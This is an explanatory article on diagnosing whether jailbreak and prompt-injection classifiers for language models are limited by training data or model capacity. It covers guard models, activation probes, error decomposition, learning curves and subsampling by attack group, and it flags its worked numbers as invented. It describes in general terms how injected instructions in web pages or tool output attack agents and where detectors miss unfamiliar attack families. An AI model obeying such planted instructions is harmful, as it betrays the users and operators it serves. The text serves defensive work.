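# Whether training data or model capacity limits a classifier of adversarial inputs

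## What can limit a classifier of adversarial inputs

A classifier of adversarial inputs is a program that scores the text going into a language model, and often the text coming out, for how likely it is to be part of an attack. Developers run these classifiers alongside chatbots and AI agents (models that act through software tools). The attacks that get most of the attention are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Many classifiers also flag undisguised harmful requests. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a slower check.

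*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. To stop the attacks that still get through, developers can collect more examples of known attacks, look for new kinds, or train a larger model. These options differ widely in cost, and one that fixes a particular fault may do nothing for another.

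In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted the essay as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei did not say in that passage whether the shortfall was in the training data or the classifiers' capacity.

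### Guard models and probes

One of the two main forms of classifier is the guard model, a whole language model that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further, on labelled examples) to classify the inputs or outputs of another model. Meta's Llama Guard was fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and WildGuard was fine-tuned from Mistral-7B (*ExpGuard*, 2026). Most open guard models wait for a complete response before they judge it. One version of Qwen3Guard instead labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as safe, unsafe or controversial while the response is still being generated (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

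A probe is far smaller. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers for every token, its activations, and a probe takes those numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The protected model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put the cost of a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate guard would take about 8 billion.

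"A better model" therefore means different things for guard models and probes. Someone building a guard model can start from a larger or better pretrained model. Someone building a probe can redesign it or read other layers, but the activations come from the protected model, which someone else has usually chosen.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A classifier flags an input when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to flag when the threshold is set to a stated false-positive rate. Because benign inputs vastly outnumber attacks, even a low false-positive rate can be a serious problem. At 1%, a service that receives a million benign messages a day flags 10,000 of them.

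How strict a classifier should be depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. By contrast, Anthropic leaned towards strictness on security questions for its model Claude Fable 5. It blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it would rather allow, and it made that margin larger than for earlier models.

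A cascade eases the trade-off. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe could flag about 5.5% of exchanges because its flags only sent exchanges to a guard model. The system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares two prompt-injection detectors built from the same small pretrained model. One caught 8% of the injections hidden in third-party material and flagged 4.2% of benign prompts. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. These figures don't show which detector is better at ranking attacks above harmless text. The paper also tests a general language model as a judge, with instructions but no extra training. Across four wordings of the instructions, detection ranged from 11% (with 1.4% false positives) to 93% (with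 18.9%). Such a judge answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust between those points.

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the traffic it is measured on. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts used to set its threshold but, at the same threshold, 26% of the harmless prompts in another benchmark.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at low false positive rates. If the scores of attacks and benign inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 implies a miss rate of about 28%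 at 1% false positives and about 57% at 0.1%. A high AUROC can also come from irrelevant features. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard evaluation from text lengths and position in the conversation alone.

### Four terms in the error

Attacks come in groups that share an origin, such as one attack family, one dataset or one red-teamer (a person who attacks the system to test it). Attacks from groups in the training set are seen (S), and attacks from other groups are unseen (U). E_S and E_U are the miss rates on S and U, measured at the same false-positive rate on the same benign traffic.

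Now take three classifiers. The first, t, is the one that training actually produced. The second, m, is the best that the model class can express on S: a model of the same design with the best possible setting of its adjustable numbers. The third, b, is the best classifier of any kind on S. "Best" means the lowest miss rate at the stated false-positive rate. The error on unseen groups is then

E_U(t) = E_S(b) + (E_S(m) − E_S(b)) + (E_S(t) − E_S(m)) + (E_U(t) − E_S(t))

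On the right, E_S(b), E_S(m) and E_S(t) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave E_U(t). The sum is an identity that holds for any classifiers and any attacks, so it is not evidence for any claim about them. Its use is to separate four quantities.

E_S(b) is the unavoidable error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) attributes it to wrong labels and to overlapping classes, where either label can be correct for the same input. For example, a penetration tester and a thief might type the same request.

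The approximation error, E_S(m) − E_S(b), is the gap between the best classifier the model class can express and the best possible classifier. It does not depend on how much data the builder has.

E_S(t) − E_S(m) is the estimation error, the gap that arises because training on finite data settles on a worse classifier than the best one in the class. The name is slightly inexact for neural networks, because the term also includes any error from the training run itself. Many texts call these last two gaps bias and variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that the two pairs of terms are similar but not the same, while *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the older split and ties estimation error to insufficient data.

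E_U(t) − E_S(t) is the extra error on unseen groups. The textbook decomposition has no such term because von Luxburg and Schölkopf assume that training and test examples come from one fixed source, an assumption that an attacker can violate.

The first three terms cannot be negative, but the fourth can be if the unseen groups happen to be easy. Only E_S(t) and E_U(t) can be measured, because nobody knows b or m. To find the size of the middle terms, a builder therefore has to change something and see how the error changes.

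A better pretrained model can reduce the third and fourth terms as well as the second, so more examples are not the only remedy for the third, nor new groups the only remedy for the fourth. If the model already represents an unfamiliar disguise much as it represents the plain request underneath, fine-tuning needs fewer examples to find the boundary, and an unseen attack family lies closer to the seen ones. In the textbook account, a larger class of models lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, but that account leaves out the benefit of pretraining. Adding new groups to the training set also moves them from U to S, which redefines every term in the sum.

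Kramár and colleagues found that changing a classifier's design could fix most of a failure that looked like a lack of training data. They trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, on short prompts only, and it missed 87.88% of attacks buried in very long inputs. Training the same design on long inputs as well cut that to 1.34%, so the design could already express a good classifier. But a new design, still trained only on short prompts, cut it to 3.03%. The new design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which stops large amounts of harmless code from diluting a brief harmful passage. The comparison with the original probe is not quite even, because false alarms on long harmless inputs rose from 0.0% to 1.17% with the new data and to 1.23% with the new design. With a lower threshold, the original probe might have caught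 some of the attacks it missed.

Missing coverage is also only part of the fourth term. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) split this kind of drop in accuracy into three parts. In their main example, a model trained in West Virginia predicts employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. They train a second classifier to tell the two states' records apart, then give most weight to the records it cannot confidently assign to either state, which form a shared population for a fair comparison. Part of the drop may come from Maryland having more people of a familiar but difficult kind, and reweighting the old data can help with that. Another part may come from similar people having different outcomes in the two states, which calls for new labels or additional features. The rest comes from people whom the training data hardly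 contained, and for that part Cai and colleagues recommend collecting new examples. For attacks, the second part would cover cases where two teams of labellers disagree about what counts as an attack.

### Three limits

It is safer to define a limit by the change that would reduce the classifier's error, because the terms "training data" and "model capacity" do not match the possible remedies exactly. A classifier is volume-limited if more examples from the groups already in the training set would reduce the error. It is coverage-limited if examples from new groups would reduce the error but more from the existing groups would not. In both cases it is data-limited. It is model-limited if a larger, better pretrained or differently built model would reduce the error on the same training data.

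Each of these is a prediction that an experiment can test. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that more did not improve it, so that probe was not volume-limited. Whether a label applies also depends on the test and the budget. A classifier that improves by a tenth of a percentage point when its training data is doubled meets the first definition, but few people would pay for that improvement.

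By definition, a classifier can't be both volume-limited and coverage-limited on the same test, but it can be volume-limited on attacks from familiar groups and coverage-limited on attacks from new ones. It can also be model-limited at the same time as either, because several terms of the sum can be large at once and more than one remedy can reduce the same term. The short-prompt probe at Google DeepMind was model-limited on long inputs, and it was also coverage-limited if more short prompts would not have helped. When more than one remedy would work, the choice depends on price. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues chose the new design.

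### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a team has collected 500 attacks from each of 50 groups and a large sample of benign traffic. It trains a guard model on the 20,000 attacks from 40 of the groups and holds out the other 10 groups. It then sets the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, 20 times the Anthropic system's 0.05%.

The classifier misses 4.8% of new attacks from the 40 training groups (the same-group test) and 22% of attacks from the 10 groups with no examples in the training set (the held-out-group test).

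The 4.8% is the sum of the first three terms, and we can't tell from it how large each one is. The fourth term is the difference, 17.2 percentage points. The team may need training data from new groups to reduce it. But a better pretrained model might remove many of those points with no new data, and the 10 groups might simply contain harder attacks. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between training and test data, controls for difficulty by holding the test examples fixed. In the invented case, the team would train a second guard model with some attacks from the 10 groups included, then test both models on the attacks from those groups that neither had seen. If the second model still missed many of them, those groups would be hard as well as unfamiliar.

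## Extrapolating the learning curve

The invented team can't tell from its 4.8% miss rate on familiar groups how much it would gain from more data. A learning curve, which plots test error against the amount of training data, gives an estimate. The team can measure one by training on parts of the data it already has. The error above the curve's floor, the level it approaches as data increases, is roughly the estimation error. The floor itself is the unavoidable error plus the approximation error.

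### Measuring the curve

1. Draw nested random subsets of the training set, each containing the one before, at sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 625, 1,250, 2,500 and so on up to 20,000 attacks. Keep the ratio of attacks to benign examples the same throughout.
2. Train the classifier afresh on each subset and retune its settings each time. As Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out, the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, so one fixed choice distorts the curve.
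3. Test every version on one fixed set of attacks that none of the subsets contains. Reset the threshold for each version so that all of them have the same false-positive rate.
4. Repeat with new random draws and average the results. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves* (1993), used 10 to 20 draws per size. At the full size only one subset exists, so repeats there vary nothing but the random numbers used in training.
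5. Fit the formula E(n) = c + a·n^(−α) to the averages.
6. Check the fit by leaving out the largest sizes, fitting to the rest, and comparing the prediction with the measured errors.

If training compute is proportional to the amount of data and each run uses half as much data as the one before, all the smaller runs together take less compute than the full-size run. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) fits the curve by weighted least squares, giving each dataset size twice the weight of the next smaller one. This keeps the curve close to the points at the largest sizes, which are nearest the range it has to predict.

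### The floor from three points

In the formula, E(n) is the test error after training on n examples, c is the floor, a sets the scale of the error above the floor, and α sets how fast that error shrinks as n grows. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the error above the floor.

Suppose the invented team has trained on 1,250, 5,000 and 20,000 attacks and measured miss rates of 13.31%, 7.66% and 4.83%. Call these E1, E2 and E3. Each step multiplies the data by four, so each step divides the distance to the floor by the same factor, r = 4^α:

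E1 − c = r(E2 − c)

E2 − c = r(E3 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c and gives

r = (E1 − E2)/(E2 − E3) = 5.65/2.83 ≈ 2.0

The second line then gives the floor:

c = E3 − (E2 − E3)/(r − 1) ≈ 4.83 − 2.83 = 2.0%

So about 2.8 points of the 4.83% miss rate are estimation error. Doubling the training data would divide that error by the square root of 2 and lower the miss rate to about 4.0%. The amount of training data therefore limits this classifier on the same-group test.

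A curve with three adjustable numbers will pass through almost any three falling points, so this fit could hardly have failed. The fit is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the last miss rate were 5.2% instead of 4.83%, r would be 2.3 and the floor 3.3%. A test set of 2,000 attacks is too small to distinguish reliably between those two miss rates. The standard error of a miss rate p measured on N attacks is √(p(1 − p)/N), or 0.48 points here, and the two rates differ by only 0.37 points. The table shows the effect of a shift of that size in each direction.

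| Miss rate at 20,000 attacks (invented) | α | Floor | Predicted miss rate at 40,000 | Attacks needed for a 3% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.46% | 0.41 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 57,000 |
| 4.83% | 0.50 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 160,000 |
| 5.20% | 0.60 | 3.3% | 4.6% | no number is enough |

A value of 4.35%, one standard error below the measured one, gives a negative floor, which is impossible. The prediction one doubling ahead is much less sensitive to this error, and a team with a budget usually needs that prediction more than the floor. Testing every version on the same attacks helps a little, since an unusually hard test set raises all the measured values together. But reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 46,000 test attacks, more than twice the size of the training set.

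### Why a power law?

The choice of formula matters at least as much as the noise. An exponential curve, E(n) = c + a·e^(−bn), passes through the same three invented points with a floor of 4.8%, and on that curve more data of the same kind would barely reduce the error. Measuring the error at a fourth training-set size would do little to show which curve is right, because at 10,000 attacks the power law gives 6.0% and the exponential 5.5%, again a difference of about one standard error.

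*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a simple model of when to expect an exponential curve and when to expect a power law. It assumes a learner that masters a situation after meeting it once. If there are K equally common situations, the share still unmastered after D examples is e^(−D/K), an exponential. If a few situations are common and a long tail of others is rare, the share falls as a power law, because some rare case is always left. Real attacks are probably closer to the second case. A dataset with equal numbers of attacks from each template on a fixed list is closer to the first, so its learning curve may flatten early even if real attacks are far more varied.

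Studies differ on which formula fits learning curves best. Most of those that Viering and Loog review favour a power law with a floor. But one study fitted curves for decision trees on 121 datasets and found a good fit on 86, of which the exponential was best on 64 and the power law on 13. That study measured only how well the formulas fitted existing points, which is an easier test than prediction. Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate and advise trying several formulas. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) does this for text classifiers, using an exponential and two power laws, one with three adjustable numbers and one with four.

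### Training error beside test error

Training error, the error on the examples the classifier learned from, is easy to measure and helps explain a disappointing test error. A classifier that misses nearly as many training attacks as new ones is underfitting. More examples won't help much, because it can't separate even the ones it has seen, and the problem is the model class, the labels or the training run. If the classifier misses few training attacks but many new ones, it is overfitting, and more examples should help.

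Cortes and colleagues turned this comparison into a way of finding the floor. As the training set grows, a limited classifier finds it harder to fit every example, so its training error rises while its test error falls. They modelled the two as approaching the same floor from opposite sides, in the simplest case symmetrically:

test error = c + a·n^(−α)

training error = c − a·n^(−α)

The sum is 2c at every size, so half the sum estimates the floor. The difference is 2a·n^(−α), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope gives α. For linear classifiers that separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, results on up to 2,560 examples predicted the errors well at several times that size. The team also used three measurements of a new digit-reading neural network to predict its error at 60,000 examples. The predicted error was less than half that of the older network, LeNet.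 Training on the full set took about three weeks and gave a result close to the prediction.

The symmetry doesn't hold for a model that can memorise its whole training set, as a guard model with billions of parameters often can. Its training error stays near zero, so the sum of the training and test errors falls with the test error. The invented guard model can't be symmetric either, because a floor of 2.0% with 2.8 points of estimation error would require a training miss rate of −0.8%. A training error near zero shows that such a model can fit the labels, but the model may still be the limit, since a better pretrained one might generalise better from the same examples. Linear probes are much closer to the classifiers that Cortes and colleagues studied, at least when the training examples far outnumber the activations that the probe reads.

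### Adding model size to the fit

The floor of one model's curve belongs to that model. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data, using six image datasets and three language datasets. The core of the formula that they fitted is

E(m, n) = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where m is the number of parameters in the model. If the data grow while the model stays the same, the error levels off at b·m^(−β) + c. If the model grows while the data stay the same, it levels off at a·n^(−α) + c. The invented floor of 2.0% could therefore be nearly all model error or nearly all unavoidable error, and no amount of data from a single model size can separate them. Curves for three model sizes could, in principle. If the sizes grow by a constant factor, the three-point calculation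 works on the three floors just as it did on the three miss rates, and with all the same sensitivity to noise.

Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data. Its predictions for larger combinations of model and dataset size had a mean relative error of 4.5%. On the language dataset WikiText-103, the error was 0.5%.

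The formula also gives the largest model worth training on a given dataset. If a builder stops caring about the model term once it is T times smaller than the data term (T might be 10), that size is

m_max = (bT/a)^(1/β) · n^(α/β)

Swapping the roles of the two terms gives the largest dataset worth collecting for a given model.

The results of Rosenfeld and colleagues may not apply to guard models. They kept all training settings fixed, so their results cover only that case. They also trained their networks from scratch, so larger networks differed from smaller ones only in size. A larger pretrained model has usually had better pretraining too, which may change a and α as well as the model term.

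### How much data a target needs

To find how many examples a target error E requires, the builder solves the one-model formula for n:

n = (a/(E − c))^(1/α)

This step magnifies small errors because the curve is nearly flat where most targets lie. In the table above, changing one measurement by 0.37 points in one direction lowers the estimate from 160,000 attacks to 57,000, while the same change in the other direction means that no number of attacks would reach the target.

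Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, measured this problem on seven computer-vision tasks. Their ImageNet classifier needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to results on up to 600,000 images. All four predicted the accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 points, but misjudged the number of images needed to reach 67% by 120,000 to 310,000. The power law's typical error in predicting accuracy at larger sizes was 24 points when fitted to a tenth of ImageNet, 10 points when fitted to a fifth, and 5 points when fitted to half.

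The power law usually underestimated how much data was needed. Starting from a tenth of ImageNet, a team that used it to collect data in a single round could have ended up with as little as 43% of the images it needed. With five rounds and a new fit after each, the worst case rose to 85%. Mahmood and colleagues then aimed slightly above the true target, by a margin that would have been just enough on an earlier dataset. With this margin and five rounds, the power law reached the true target on every other dataset with at most about 2.5 times the necessary data. With a single round, the margin can cause severe overestimates. On one task, it raised the estimate from 58% of the requirement to more than 20 times the requirement.

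Predicting performance accurately didn't guarantee a sensible estimate of how much data to collect, either. A formula based on the arctangent function, fitted to a tenth of ImageNet, had a typical error of only 3 points, but its first-round estimate for reaching the 67% target was about 4.5 million images. For a final round, Mahmood and colleagues suggest fitting several formulas and using the highest and lowest estimates as a range. In image classification, that range contained the amount of data needed more than 80% of the time.

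A team buying attacks should probably expect larger errors than these. The vision experiments drew every new image at random from the same source as the old ones, while red-teamers change their methods from one round to the next. That is another reason to buy in several rounds.

### Curves that bend or rise

Extrapolating a learning curve means assuming that it will keep its shape, and Viering and Loog collect many cases where it doesn't. Sometimes the error stays high for a long time and then drops suddenly, or rises to a peak before falling again. The peak is typical of certain linear classifiers when the number of training examples is close to the number of input features. The error of a linear probe that reads 5,000 activations might peak at around 5,000 examples, and a team that stopped there would wrongly conclude that more data does harm. A well-tuned penalty on large weights can remove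 the peak. More rarely, the error falls and then rises without falling again. This can happen because training minimises a stand-in for the error rate, not the rate itself.

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined learning curves from 265 datasets. On about 14% of the curves, error rose with more data or the gains failed to shrink steadily, counting only statistically significant cases. The rate was 5.3% for logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, and 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The usual formulas fitted these curves significantly worse than the rest. All the datasets were tables of numbers and categories, so the rates may be quite different for text classifiers.

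A more flexible formula can follow a bend in the learning curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) joins several power laws with smooth transitions, and its formula extrapolated considerably better than other formulas on a wide range of tasks. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to cover data, model size and training settings together, including cases where a model overfits because it sees the same data repeatedly. It reports much better extrapolation than with earlier formulas, including the three-term sum above.

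But the 2022 formula has more parameters to estimate. With a single bend it has six, compared with three for the simple power law, so a team that has measured six sizes has no points left to check the fit. And no formula can reliably locate a bend beyond the largest measured size if the earlier points show no sign of it. Bends at the small end are easier to handle. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) models the few-example and many-example ranges separately, and a team with little data can drop sizes at which the classifier is hardly better than guessing.

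### When the curve is flat

Sometimes the learning curve is flat. GuardReasoner is a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *PSRT*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced this reasoning with a fixed block of learned vectors, so that the guard can answer almost at once. They trained the block on random samples of 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples, for guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and tested the results on four benchmarks. More data brought no significant improvement, and 2,500 or 5,000 examples were generally enough.

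The experiment varied only the data used to train the block. The guards had already been trained, and their weights stayed fixed. For the largest guard, the block has about a million adjustable numbers, against 8 billion in the guard, and is meant to bring out judgements that the guard can already make. With 40,000 examples, the guard's F1 on each of the four benchmarks was within 0.022 of its score with written reasoning. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.) So a few thousand examples are enough to train the block, but the flat curve doesn't show whether the guards had reached the limit of their capacity or what more data would do for them.

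Zhao and colleagues could also have missed small gains. They used one random seed, and the smallest benchmark has only 232 harmful prompts, so a detection rate near 90% on it has a standard error of about 2 points.

A flat curve under random subsampling doesn't show a model limit, even when a team retrains the whole classifier at every size, because the examples may be redundant. In the invented example, a random subset of 1,250 attacks contains about 31 from each of the 40 groups. If a group consists of rewordings of one trick, training on 31 of them may improve the classifier nearly as much as training on 500.

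The test may also be saturated. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks in a benchmark has little room to improve on it, and some of its remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. A summary score such as F1 or AUROC can stay level while the miss rate at a low false-positive rate is still falling.

A flat curve may also mean that the training set lacks whole groups. Random subsets keep all the groups in roughly their original proportions, so every point on the invented curve comes from the same 40 groups. A classifier limited by coverage would therefore produce a flat curve. The same doubt applies to the Constitutional Classifiers probe that stopped improving at about a quarter of its data. To find out which explanation is right, a team has to change the model while keeping the data fixed, or draw its subsets by group instead of by example.

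## Subsampling by group to separate volume from coverage

Even a very small random subset contains nearly every group. If the hypothetical team draws 200 attacks at random from its 20,000, the chance that any particular group is missing is about (39/40)^200, or 0.6%. Random subsampling therefore measures only the effect of volume. To measure the effect of coverage, the team has to choose groups first and then draw examples from them.

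### Three ways to cut the training set

All of these designs use the same model, training settings, test attacks and false-positive rate. The 10 held-out groups are never used for training.

The simplest design keeps all 40 groups and cuts each one equally, for example from 500 attacks to 125. If the miss rate is still falling as the groups approach full size, volume limits the classifier on that test. If the miss rate is flat, volume is not the limit, but coverage or the model might be. Three to five draws per size should be enough, because two random samples of 125 attacks from the same group tend to be similar.

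*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this design. Its detector uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its first few output tokens, and was trained on between 1 and 200 attacks of each type. With one example per type, it caught 96.6% of attacks on Llama 2, and with 200 it caught 99.8%. On Vicuna, the same increase raised detection from 76% to 94% and cut false positives from 23% to 12%. The Vicuna detector was clearly limited by data volume over that range, at least on attack types in its training data.

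Another design removes whole groups and leaves the rest at full size, for example by training on 10 groups of 500 attacks. This also shrinks the total, which alone could raise the miss rate, so the fair comparison is with a thinned set of the same total, such as 40 groups of 125. If the classifier trained on 10 groups does much worse on the held-out-group test, variety matters more than volume. If neither removing groups nor thinning them raises the miss rate, the limit may be the model, the labels or a saturated test. The same-group test is less useful here because every removed group becomes an unseen one.

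Removing groups takes more draws than thinning because the result depends heavily on which groups remain. If the miss rate varies between draws with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three draws has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the average of ten has a standard error of 1.6. It helps to split the 40 groups into four sets of 10 and train once on each set, so that every group is used equally often, and then to repeat this with a new split.

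The last design varies one group from 0 to 500 attacks while the other 39 stay at full size. The total changes by only 2.5%, so almost any change in the miss rate on that group comes from its own examples. There are four common patterns:

- The miss rate is low even at zero, which means that other groups already cover this one.
- It drops steeply and then levels off, so a few examples are enough.
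- It is still falling at 500, so the classifier is volume-limited on this group.
- It is high and flat throughout, which points to the model or the labels.

With the smallest subsamples, results can vary with which few examples are drawn, so ten or more draws are sensible at those sizes. Testing five sizes for each of 40 groups would take 200 training runs per draw, so most teams would only do this for the few groups with the most misses.

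### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of repetition within groups. They need it when they interview several people in each village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. Suppose that n examples fall into equal groups of m, and that any two examples from the same group have correlation ρ, while examples from different groups have none. If a statistician averages some quantity with variance σ² over all of them, each example shares a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its group. The variance of the average is then

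(σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent examples it would be σ²/n. The sample is therefore worth only

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples, and this number is the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, it equals n. If ρ is 1, every group is one example repeated m times, and the effective size is just the number of groups.

The table applies the formula to the invented team's results on the held-out-group test, taking ρ to be 0.05.

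| Training set (invented) | Attacks | Effective size | Miss rate on held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 groups of 500 | 20,000 | 771 | 22% |
| 40 groups of 125 | 5,000 | 694 | 24% |
| 10 groups of 500 | 5,000 | 193 | 38% |

Discarding three quarters of the examples in every group lowers the score by 2 points, while discarding three quarters of the groups lowers it by 16, even though the same number of examples remains. By the formula, the effective size approaches the number of groups divided by ρ as m grows. That limit is 800 here, and the team already has 771, so more examples from the existing groups could add only about 29. Another 40 groups of 500 would raise the effective size to 1,541.

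For practical purposes, coverage limits the classifier on the held-out-group test, though the 2 points might mean that volume still helps a little. The experiment measures how much the existing groups helped, and new ones might help less. A run with 20 groups would show whether the second doubling in the number of groups helped as much as the first.

The formula is only a guide for classifiers, because it describes the precision of an average, while a classifier learns a boundary. It fails badly for groups already in the training data. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 attacks raises the effective size by only 11%, yet the same increase cut misses on the same-group test from 7.66% to 4.83% in the previous section. With more examples from a group, the classifier learns details of that group, which help with new attacks from it but hardly at all with attacks from elsewhere. The value of ρ is also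 a guess, and it would differ between features of the text.

A miss rate, however, is an average, so the formula applies directly to the test set. The 5,000 held-out attacks come from only 10 groups. If misses within a group also have a correlation of 0.05, the test set is equivalent to 193 independent attacks, and the standard error of the 22% miss rate is about 3 points, not 0.6. Testing both classifiers on the same attacks removes some of this noise from the comparison, but the team still can't be sure that the 2-point difference is real. The 14-point difference between the two smaller training sets is much more likely to be real.

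### Choosing the groups

The results depend on what counts as a group. The team can group attacks by family, red-teamer, dataset, the model that generated them, or date. The best choice is usually whatever will be new in deployment, so a team worried about new techniques should group by attack family. Grouping by date simulates the passage of time, and grouping by red-teamer or generating model shows whether the classifier has only learned patterns specific to one source.

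Detailed labels let a team group the same data in several ways. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pairs of web pages, each made up of a page with a prompt injection and the same page without it. They labelled every injection by attack type (24 types), position on the page (18 positions), goal, style, language and date. They also kept each pair together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the clean copy of a test page can't appear in the training set.

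Groups with different names can contain similar attacks. When Candogan and colleagues trained their Vicuna detector on attacks from one gradient-based method, it caught 71% of attacks from another gradient-based method but none from a method that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. When they trained it on attacks from a method that uses a language model as the attacker, it caught 83% of new attacks from that method and 84% from a second method of the same kind. The five methods therefore behave more like three groups. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) shows a similar pattern. Its classifiers were nearly perfect on three held-out types that closely resembled types in the training data, but missed 8% of the type that was most unlike the rest.

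Groups that are too narrow make coverage look better than it is, because removing one leaves similar groups in the data. If the groups are very broad, a team may have only five, which is too few to vary the number much.

Groups also differ in how repetitive they are. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors on 12 released attack families. In one family, the prompts all share one underlying request and differ mainly in a string of characters at the end, so ρ must be high for any feature that depends on the topic. Counting these prompts as hundreds of independent attacks would badly overestimate the amount of independent data. The paper's replacement set has 850 different requests in the same attack template.

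An easy way to check any grouping is to shuffle the group labels and repeat the removal experiment. Removing shuffled groups is the same as removing examples at random. If removing the real groups hurts the classifier's performance no more than that, the grouping doesn't capture any variety that affects performance.

### Near-duplicates that cross groups

The designs also assume that removing a group removes its content. If copies of its attacks remain in other groups, removal looks harmless and the team will underestimate the need for coverage. Copies shared between training and held-out groups also make the miss rate on the held-out-group test too low.

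Sometimes the remedy is to merge groups. *When Benchmarks Lie*, which holds out one dataset at a time, merged two datasets because both used the same system prompts for a password-guarding game. A team can also cluster similar texts first and keep each cluster within one group. Searching only for shared strings can miss paraphrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) admits a data source only if at most 5% of its documents share a run of 13 tokens with the training data and at most 5% have a near-duplicate in meaning there, as measured by a separate language model. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, had few shared runs but a paraphrase rate of about 15%.

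Removing a contaminated group from the test set also changes the mix of attacks, which makes the scores before and after hard to compare. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a guard model caught 80.6% of the attacks in one benchmark. After excluding a contaminated category, it reports 78.4%. The guard had caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category, perhaps because of the contamination and perhaps because they were easy. The drop in the overall rate can't distinguish these explanations.

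Overlap in the form of the input may matter more than overlap in wording. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared the training data of prompt-injection detectors with the benchmarks used to test them. One detector's training set contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in an agent benchmark, but as short prompts instead of text planted in the output of software tools. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had trained on public datasets that contained instructions planted in documents and tool output, but the paper found none of the benchmarks' attack strings in them. It concludes that the form of the input transfers but the attack strings do not. A team building detectors for agents should probably treat the form of the input as a separate grouping.

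### Separate curves for each group

An average over groups can hide one group that needs more examples and another that would gain nothing from them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, dealt with this problem for groups of people, such as men and women in census data. They split the error on each group into three parts:

error on group g = noise + bias + variance

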